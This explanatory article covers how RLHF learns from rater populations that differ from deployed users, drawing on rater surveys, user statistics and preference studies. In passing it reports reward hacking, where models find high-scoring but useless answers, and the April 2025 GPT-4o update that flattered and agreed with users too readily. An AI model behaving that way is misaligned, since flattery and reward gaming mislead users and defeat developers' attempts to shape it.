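# Mismatch between feedback populations and deployment users in reinforcement learning from human feedback

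## What does reinforcement learning from human feedback learn, and from whom?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of the systems' output. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that are easier to recognise than to specify, such as a tactful tone or the right amount of detail. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's modern form to a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games, and its fame to the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

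The raters who compare a model's answers, whether paid or volunteer, are mostly not the people who later use the model. If raters and users prefer different answers, a model that has learned the raters' preferences may serve users badly.

### From a prompt to a trained model

Lambert takes InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022, as the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Before using any feedback, OpenAI took a model that could only continue text and trained it to answer questions by imitating roughly 10,000 worked examples.

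Collecting feedback starts with a prompt, meaning a question or request. The model writes two answers, and a rater reads both and picks one. Some interfaces ask for more detail, such as the eight-point scale without ties in Anthropic's early work, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced that scale to a binary choice before training. The record of the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice is called a comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The record doesn't show whether the rater chose it for the correct name, the caution or the fuller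 reply.

Many thousands of comparisons (InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts at this stage) then train the reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. In the final stage the language model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is

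average reward − β × KL(model in training ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets the price of moving. Raters take no part in this stage. The reward model stands in for them, so whatever it has wrongly learned about people's preferences goes straight into the language model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut that trains the language model directly on the same comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the result depends just as much on who supplied them.

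RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the rater's taste matters little. According to Lambert, the preference stage handles the style of a model's language and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. There is also least reason to expect everyone to agree on these. AI systems supply some of the comparisons too. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how many, though Lambert reports that those companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

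### What the reward model fits

To turn choices into numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference in reward:

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the probability, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

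Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison the loss, or penalty, is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. If four raters judge the same pair and three choose A, the average loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.80 when A's score is 3 higher, which gives A a predicted probability of 0.95. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when A's score is about 1.1 higher, because the predicted probability then equals the share of raters who chose A, three quarters.

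The fitted difference in reward encodes a share of choices, and quite different populations can produce the same share. If A is chosen three times in four, everyone could mildly prefer A and choose it that often, or three people in four could always want A and the fourth never. The standard Bradley-Terry model corresponds to the first case because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) formally describes RLHF with a single human whose desires fit a single reward function, though it adds that reality departs from this framework in several ways.

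### A sample of one population, a model for another

Choosing the reward model with the lowest average loss on the collected comparisons is a case of empirical risk minimisation, a learning principle that Vapnik (1991) discussed in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. The developer wants a low expected loss over a whole population, but can't compute it without the whole population's choices, so they minimise the average loss on a sample instead. The law of large numbers justifies this substitution, provided that the sample comes from that population.

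*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF in a way that explicitly includes the individuals who give feedback. A person is drawn at random, followed by n prompts of the sort that this person brings. Two answers are sampled for each prompt, and the person chooses between them. This is repeated for m people, and the training loss is the average over all m × n comparisons.

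Let P be the distribution of people from which the raters come, and Q the distribution of users. Three different losses are then in play for any reward model r:

- L̂(r), its average loss on the comparisons collected;
- L_P(r), its expected loss on the choices of a person drawn from P;
- L_Q(r), its expected loss on the choices of a person drawn from Q.

Developers minimise L̂, which comes closer to L_P as they recruit more raters from the same source. The quantity that matters to users is L_Q, which appears nowhere in the procedure. Barreto and colleagues state that the average opinion the method models is a good target only if the people sampled are representative of the target users.

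This notation separates three errors that are easy to confuse. L̂ is a poor estimate of L_P when too few people give feedback. If the feedback population doesn't represent the users, L_P is a poor guide to L_Q, however large the sample. A pooled reward model, which gives an answer the same score for every user, averages over people who disagree, even when P and Q are identical and the sample is very large.

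### How feedback can differ from use

The most obvious difference is between the people who give feedback and the people who use the model. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and there is no reason to expect such a workforce to resemble a worldwide public. The population gap includes only the differences between P and Q that change which answers people prefer. If the raters were all left-handed, for example, it would probably not matter.

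The prompts used to collect feedback can differ from those in deployment even when the feedback providers resemble the users. Casper and colleagues suggest that feedback should ideally cover prompts similar to those the deployed model will receive, with extra weight on the ones that are hard for the reward model. They observe that, in practice, the conversations people hold or write for data collection may not match any particular distribution well. Even a panel that mirrored the user population perfectly would provide little feedback on tax questions if none of its members asked one. Users always write the prompt and judge the answer themselves, but it is unsettled whether the same person should do both when feedback is collected, a question Lambert credits to the researcher John Schulman.

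Raters and users also judge answers under different circumstances. A user wants the answer for something and has to deal with the consequences if it is wrong, while a rater is working through a queue under written instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue, demographics and interface design among the things that change people's judgments. Fatigue, instructions and interface design are part of the rating session, unlike culture and expertise, so the same person may judge differently without them.

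Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out when raters' states would bias the data. They let the reward a rater assigns to an answer depend on the rater's state at the time, so the collected data reflect an average over states. If these states shift ratings randomly around a stable judgment, the variation is noise, and collecting more labels averages it out. If long spells of stressful work shift ratings in the same direction, the bias remains after averaging, and recruiting more raters into the same conditions does not remove it. The reasoning is sound, but they present it as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and have not measured an effect. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with less from ranking answers.

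Some companies now show users two answers in the product itself and ask which is better. This brings the prompts and circumstances much closer to ordinary use, but the people who answer may not represent all users, since only some will reply.

### Who is present, and what they prefer

Two kinds of change between training and use are important here. Covariate shift, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it, is a change in the inputs but not in how they relate to labels. Its example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their labels change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups whose proportions change.

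In a hypothetical example, a prompt asks about a drug dose, and one of the two answers is terse and technical. Among nurses, 90% prefer the terse answer, compared with 30% of patients. If 80% of raters are nurses and the rest are patients, 78% of raters prefer it. If 80% of users are patients and the rest are nurses, 42% of users do. Each group's preferences stay the same, so the difference comes only from the proportions of nurses and patients. Preferences can also differ within a group. For example, nurses who rate answers for pay might like the terse answer, while nurses on a night shift want the explanation spelled out. In that case, adjusting the proportions of nurses and patients will not recover what the night-shift nurses want.

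The recorded data partly determine which of the two cases a developer appears to face. If the data include the rater's occupation, the first case is visibly a change in the mixture. Without it, the developer sees only that, for the same prompt and pair of answers, the share preferring a given answer is 78% in one place and 42% in another, which looks exactly like a change of preference. Datasets often lack such details. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the typical dataset as prompts, answers and a label, often with timestamps but only sometimes with rater identities.

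### The shift in the model's own answers

In writing on RLHF, "distribution shift" usually means a change in the model's answers rather than a difference between raters and users. Raters judge answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then changes the model, and its new answers look less and less like the rated ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the reward model's scores then keep rising while the quality that people see stagnates or falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same explanation for reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well but fail to serve their purpose, because training has led it to give kinds of answers that the comparisons barely cover.

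This would happen even if every user were also a rater, because it depends on the answers being compared and not on who compares them. It therefore has different remedies. One is to collect new comparisons on the current model's answers, which Lambert describes as established practice, but collecting them from the same workforce does not change P. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old comparisons, multiplying each one's loss by the probability of its two answers under the current model divided by their probability under the original. This outperformed standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. They could compute the ratio because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it might give. There is no such formula for people, so someone has to find out how common each kind of person is among the raters and among the users.

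### An old problem, still open

In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed selecting representative raters among the problems of RLHF. They classed it as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could reasonably address it. The edition of Lambert's textbook dated 29 November 2026 still lists it under open questions. Lambert asks who produces the data, whether the group is diverse, how a lack of diversity would show in the model, and how many people it takes to represent a given population. He also asks whether preferences expressed in a professional setting carry over to downstream users. Outsiders cannot easily answer these questions because, Lambert writes, as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

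## How do the people who give feedback differ from the people who use the model?

Most public detail about raters dates from 2020 to 2022, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published survey results about them in the appendices of research papers. Most public detail about users dates from 2025 and 2026, so outsiders can only compare the raters of early models with the users of recent ones.

### Raters in the early papers

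OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers for InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the contractors came through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants had to pass a test in which they ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI looked for people who agreed with the researchers' judgments at least 75% of the time. The researchers also wanted a team that could recognise offensive material about many groups. Because they could not legally hire by demographic category, they asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The team was therefore not a random sample even of the available freelancers, since agreeing with OpenAI's staff improved an applicant's chances of being hired.

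Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. The nationality percentages match 18 replies: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Each person accounts for five or six percentage points, and nobody knows how the other half of the team would have answered.

Anthropic's raters at that time were a different population. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited US workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and added freelancers from Upwork. They had also tried Mechanical Turk's international workforce, but spot checks suggested that its work was considerably worse, though they did not study this systematically. They then formed a "select" group and chose its Mechanical Turk workers mainly for how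 sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, general workers | Anthropic, select workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey replies | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

The two companies were building similar assistants, yet their raters differed sharply in age and ethnicity, largely because of where each company recruited.

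Surveys like these count every worker once, so they don't show how unevenly the work was spread. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of their data. Training averages the loss over comparisons, so a rater who supplies more of them has more influence. If 100 other people (an invented number) supplied the remaining 20%, each of the 20 would count for twenty times as much as each of the 100. For training, P is the distribution weighted by how many comparisons each rater supplied.

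The companies acknowledged that their raters might not represent the public. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, Stiennon and colleagues described their raters as more likely to be White and American, and argued that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect. In *LaMDA* (2022), Google's researchers wrote that their crowdworkers might not fully reflect the user base because too many were aged 25 to 34. Ouyang and colleagues called their own group "clearly not representative" of the people who would use their models or be affected by them.

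Ouyang and colleagues also discussed whose preferences InstructGPT had learned, and they included the researchers and OpenAI's customers as well as the raters. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from customers, and for most of the project those customers came off a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. The raters did not know where an answer would appear or who would read it, so they had to infer from the prompt alone what its writer wanted.

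To check whether InstructGPT pleased people outside the team, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the entry test. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The researchers also trained reward models on four fifths of the raters at a time. These models correctly predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the raters left out 69.6% of the time. Forty raters may therefore have been enough to represent the workforce they came from. But the second group came from the same two suppliers, so its approval is weak evidence about what users prefer.

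### Raters since 2025

None of the leading companies appears to have published a comparable survey of the raters behind its current models, and much of the recent detail comes from journalists. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several replies. Sometimes the screen also shows a summary of the user's past ChatGPT use, occasionally including where they may live. The contractor has more context than InstructGPT's raters had, but still has to guess what a stranger wanted. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

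According to an internal document cited in a second report, Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them may not compare answers, but a workforce of that size suggests that asking too few people is a smaller worry than it was in 2022, though the number of contractors doesn't show whether they are the right people to ask.

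Some contractors had used AI to do their work. All three OpenAI contractors who spoke to Cox said that the rules forbid this, and two said that people had lost their jobs over it. When a contractor passes the task to a chatbot, the data records the chatbot's judgment as a person's. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Accounts from four anonymous workers can't establish how common these practices are, but they show that paid, supervised workers don't always give sincere judgments.

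Mercor calls its contractors experts, and suppliers recruit from skilled professions. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) lists Outlier among several platforms that try to recruit journalists. But the work may have little to do with the profession. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a freelance journalist who checks AI-generated videos said he felt he was "not using journalism skills at all". Another interviewee joined xAI as a trainer for its chatbot Grok after looking for entry-level media work for four or five months. If such cases are typical, expert raters are educated people who need the income, and neither trait is spread evenly among users.

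Business decisions can also change the pool of raters. In June 2025, OpenAI was ending its use of Scale AI, one of InstructGPT's two sources of raters, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*. OpenAI's competitor Meta had just agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI. Buyers also filter what raters produce. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with buyers likely to discard more of the early batches because of their quality. Raters' preferences can also keep influencing a model after the raters are replaced. A 2025 WIRED report, excerpted on Slashdot, cited internal documents suggesting that the contractor GlobalLogic was using human raters to train a system that would rate Google's AI automatically and eventually replace them.

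Developers have not disclosed their current raters' countries, languages, ages or education, how many comparisons each group supplies, or what share of the comparisons comes from users.

### The users of ChatGPT

OpenAI discloses far more about its users. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a 2025 study in which OpenAI researchers and a Harvard economist classified 1.58 million messages that adults sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and July 2025. The company has published updates throughout 2026 under the name OpenAI Signals. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August.

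ChatGPT's users changed quickly. About 80% had typically masculine first names when it launched, but by June 2025 more than half of weekly users had typically feminine ones, Quartz reported from the 2025 study. The study also found that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from users who had given their age. People under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, but older users' share was growing. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

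These averages hide large differences between countries. In India, people under 30 sent 80% of messages, according to Mehta's *OpenAI says 18 to 24-year-olds account for nearly 50% of ChatGPT usage* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Brazil and Poland among the countries where users with feminine names most clearly send more messages than users with masculine names, and Pakistan and Bangladesh among those where they most clearly send fewer. Relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

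Language is the clearest difference between these users and the documented raters. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and Anthropic recruited most of its raters in the United States. Gender differs little. Whether age differs depends on the group of raters. InstructGPT's were young, like ChatGPT's users, but none of the 115 general workers in Anthropic's survey was under 25. These comparisons are limited because Anthropic and ChatGPT have different users, and the raters changed between 2022 and 2026. If companies now recruit in dozens of languages, much of the language difference may have gone, but they have not published figures that would show this.

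Users supply prompts as well as preferences, so what they use the model for also matters. According to OpenAI, the leading uses of ChatGPT in 2026 were practical guidance, writing and finding information. People were more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have it produce something or carry out a task, while outside work they mostly asked for information. Making and analysing images and other media accounted for 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* quotes the 2025 study's finding that only 1.9% of conversations concerned relationships, feelings and personal reflection, though with so many users that is still a very large number of conversations. By contrast, 45.6% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were in the category "generation" (writing a story, for example), and 12.4% were open questions.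 OpenAI has since changed its categories, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

OpenAI's published figures are not enough for a developer to determine the distribution Q. OpenAI infers gender from first names, omitting ambiguous ones, and relies on self-reported ages. OpenAI (2026) excludes users who have declared that they are under 18 and those who have opted out of training, although the model serves both groups. The data also omit business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that this probably underrepresents business and technical use. Countries are ranked by messages per person, which is not enough to calculate each country's share of users. The updates mostly report age and gender separately. A developer might learn that half the users are women and that half the users write mainly in languages other than English,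 but not how many women do.

A developer who wants the raters to match the users also has to choose whether to count people or messages, and neither choice is wrong. OpenAI reports language as a share of users but age as a share of messages, and the two measures can differ widely when some people write far more than others. Someone who asks fifty questions a day counts the same as someone who asks one a month if Q weights people equally, but about 1,500 times as much if Q weights messages equally.

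### Feedback from the users themselves

Asking users for feedback may not remove the mismatch, because not everyone who can give feedback does. Users do have advantages as a source of feedback, since they wrote the prompts, know what they meant, and are numerous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) argues that the people giving feedback became much more diverse once every ChatGPT user, in 193 countries, could give it.

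Suppose half of a model's users are enthusiasts who respond to 4% of requests for a vote, while the other half respond to 1%. If both halves see equally many requests, the enthusiasts cast 80% of the votes. Now suppose that 70% of enthusiasts prefer answer A, compared with 40% of the rest. Answer A then receives 64% of the votes, although only 55% of users prefer it. Collecting ten times as many votes would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 64%. P still differs from Q even though every voter is a user, because the voters don't represent all users equally. In practice, heavy users probably also see more requests, which gives them more weight.

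Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings add another kind of selection because users decide when to give them, whereas the company decides when to show two answers side by side and ask for a choice. Users may rate mainly the answers that delight or annoy them. The ratings would then overrepresent unusually good and bad answers, even if every group of users rated equally often. Each rating also applies to only one answer, so it does not directly give a comparison.

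It isn't always clear how these votes are used. Lambert notes that some applications use them to train future models, while others use them only to compare models. He also describes a ChatGPT vote in which the two answers were so similar in content that even a careful user would have had little basis for choosing between them.

### Careless votes

Some users click one of the two answers just to dismiss the question. A company can check paid raters for carelessness by including questions to which it knows the answer or by asking the same question twice. Neither check works with users, who write their own prompts and have no obligation to the company. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose identifying careless users without extra questions by generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer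 more often than a careless user.

They describe each user's behaviour with one equation:

Pr(the user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of the whole population that would prefer the stronger model's answer to this prompt, and η is the user's attentiveness. A user with η = 0 chooses at random, and a user with η = 1 chooses the stronger model's answer with probability p. If p averages 0.7 over a user's prompts, the user picks the stronger model 50% of the time at η = 0, 60% at η = 0.5, and 70% at η = 1.

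The company can't observe η, so Cai and Li estimate it from each user's past votes. Their algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness is distributed among users, uses the votes to work out how attentive each user probably is, revises the guess to fit, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The company then discards the votes of users who fall below a chosen level. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models they trained. The method needs a reasonable number of votes from each person. With only ten votes, someone voting at random has about a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times, and so looking like an attentive user.

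A more basic difficulty is that different causes can produce the same votes. Cai and Li point out that a fully attentive user with an average p of 0.6 and a user with η = 0.2 and an average p of 1 both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. For most of their analysis, they assume that average p is known and the same for everyone. They suggest that engineers or language experts estimate it by labelling a few dozen examples, which gives a small group of experts a say in which users count as attentive.

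The method can also misclassify users with unusual taste as careless. A careful user who likes short answers might pick the stronger model only 45% of the time if that model tends to write long ones. Since η can't go below zero, the best-fitting value is 0, and the filter removes this user's votes as if they were random. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account when the average differs between users. That would help if users who like short answers formed their own group, but the company would have to find the group first. Without such a step, filtering removes noise but may also widen the population gap by leaving only the voters who agree with the majority.

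### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Attentive votes from real users can still push a model in a direction its developer does not want. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

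OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and included newer data, and the company thought that each change might have contributed. Before release, users in a small trial seemed to like the update, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. A click records someone's immediate reaction to an answer, and flattery can earn good ratings whoever is clicking. In 2026, the tasks of the paid contractors on Project Lily included making ChatGPT less sycophantic, according to the documents Cox saw.

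## Do these differences change which answers people prefer?

The differences in language and age between raters and users matter for training only if people who differ in these ways prefer different answers. Researchers can check this by asking several groups to judge the same models or, better, the same answers.

### Rankings by age, politics and region

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that compared 28 language models using the votes of 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant picked a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, and typically six, the participant chose an overall winner or declared a tie, and also judged four narrower qualities, such as communication style. The researchers recruited for 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic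 groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK.

One person belongs to several strata, so the vote of a young Black Democrat could reflect age, ethnicity or politics. To separate these influences, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model. For a given person, model i's advantage over model j is

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

Here θ is a model's general appeal, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the person's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances that i wins, ties or loses are in the proportions e^η : ν : e^(−η), where ν sets how common ties are. The statistical model is hierarchical, so it also estimates how much the groups differ in general. If age groups, for example, seem to differ little, it pulls their adjustments towards zero, so a chance run of votes in one stratum has less effect. For the overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues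 weighted the groups by their shares in census data (post-stratification).

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. Rankings varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34, so a developer who had asked only that group would have chosen it. It ranked second among Britons of that age, but among people aged 55 and over it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

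Ranks can make small differences look large. If five models each win between 50% and 51% of their comparisons, a change of one percentage point can move a model from the top of the five to the bottom. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so some of the 2.8-place shift must be due to chance. But the strata were similar in size, so chance should have shifted ranks about equally for age, politics and ethnicity, and it does not easily explain why ranks shifted twice as far by age as by ethnicity.

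All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. Prolific sells access to people like them, so it benefits if developers believe that demographics matter. The researchers have released the data, so others can check the analysis. The participants had also chosen to join a paid online panel. Census weights correct the panel's mix of ages, ethnicities and political views, but not other differences between people who sign up for online studies and people who don't. This may matter most for the oldest group, if people over 55 who join such panels are unusually comfortable with computers.

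The PRISM dataset covers more of the world, though it also relied on Prolific and on English speakers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom then talked to some of 21 models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to the person, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

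Rankings again depended on who was voting. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. The small model Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But the dataset contains only 60 people from Asia and 118 from Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people often differ on which of the top ten models is best, so the shifts in Asia and Africa are weak evidence of regional taste.

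### Who chooses the model, and who has to use it

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew a sample of participants, found the model that this sample rated highest, and checked how the wider population had rated it. They repeated this many times for samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from a group that roughly matched the US census, and for samples of 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over. A British version of the simulation gave similar results.

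Smaller samples more often chose a model that the population liked less. The makeup of the sample also mattered, as the US population as a whole did worse when 100 men chose the model than when 100 representative people did.

Models chosen by samples of 100 White people suited the US population as a whole slightly better than models chosen by representative samples of the same size, but they suited non-White participants less well. This may be because a sample drawn only from the majority contains no dissenting minority and so identifies the majority's favourite more reliably, which raises average satisfaction at the minority's expense. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the unrepresentative sample was better.

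In the US sample, people chose the most popular model as their favourite in 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually against three other models. That is well above the 25% expected if all four were equally good. But people chose a different model in most of these conversations, and a larger or more representative sample would not have changed that. Some of them may have liked the most popular model almost as much as the one they chose.

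These experiments compare existing models. Kirk and colleagues did not train any models on feedback from men or from White people, so the results show how the choice of sample affects model selection. The effect on training could be larger or smaller.

### Taste or topic?

In both HUMAINE and PRISM, participants chose their own topics. Older people might prefer Gemini because of its manner, or because they ask more about their health and Gemini answers those questions well. Either way, young raters' preferences would poorly predict those of older users, but if the difference comes from the topics, a developer could address it by giving the same young raters more health questions.

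Topic affects the rankings. In PRISM, the open model Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Kirk and colleagues say that their sampling experiment cannot separate the two explanations. They found that people from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked in some form whether God exists. Individuals still preferred different answers when the prompts meant the same thing.

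Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, removed the problem by drawing every rater's questions and answers from one common set. Their 1,095 participants in the US and Germany rated answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Participants aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 did. (These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and probably describe odds, not points on the scale.)

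Groups can rate answers differently and still prefer the same ones. If men rated every answer as slightly less toxic than women did, both groups would still rank the answers in the same order, and a reward model trained on comparisons would learn the same thing from both. Ali and colleagues provide more direct evidence by training separate versions of seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Versions trained on feedback from liberals, White people and women scored between 3.4 and 5.0 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than versions trained on feedback from conservatives, Black people and men, respectively. The raters' identity therefore had a modest effect on the trained models. The effect may be smaller for ordinary requests, because the researchers took their answers from a model without safety filtering, partly to ensure that some would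 be objectionable.

### Overused words

Many readers complain that chatbots overuse words such as "delve". One theory is that the habit comes from raters in Africa and Asia, whose varieties of English may use these words more. If so, it would be a clear case of a population gap, with one group's taste in words imposed on another.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested part of this theory. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before preference training and one from after, continue thousands of medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, and the earlier one 0.6 times. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar length and content, each pairing an abstract that had many of the words the later version favoured with one that had few. Participants from the Global South, 90% of them in Africa,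 chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This figure excludes nearly half of the possible ratings, mostly because participants failed attention checks or answered too fast.

A preference this slight could still have a large effect on a model. In the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how training amplifies such differences. If training reaches its ideal optimum, it multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the odds of the wordier abstract would rise by a factor of about 2.6.

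The experiment supports the idea that raters' preferences contribute to overused words, but it does not show that raters and users differ, because Juzek and Ward tested no comparison group of users. They infer the gap because raters often live in the Global South while most published criticism comes from the Global North. They also did not test "delve", because they removed abstracts containing the best-known AI words. When a pair included "nuanced", participants preferred the abstract with more of the favoured words only 46.6% of the time, so they may share some of the users' irritation. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, region, dialect or the task explains the result. The task could matter because anyone skimming unfamiliar science might take an impressive word as a sign of quality. Showing the same 30 pairs to British or American users would be a simple way to test whether their preferences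 differ.

### The same person, asked twice

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone wanted the same answers, because people do not always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, this is the rate to expect if each person picks the answer they really prefer 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes would then disagree on 32% of comparisons. This is only a rough estimate, because the study had just ten participants.

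Independent mistakes of this kind usually shrink the measured differences between large groups rather than create them. In the earlier example of nurses and patients, 78% of raters and 42% of users preferred the terse answer. If everyone mistakenly picked the answer they didn't prefer one time in five, the observed shares would be 67% and 45%, shrinking the gap from 36 percentage points to 22. In small groups, such as PRISM's 60 participants from Asia, the same mistakes can produce an apparent gap where none exists.

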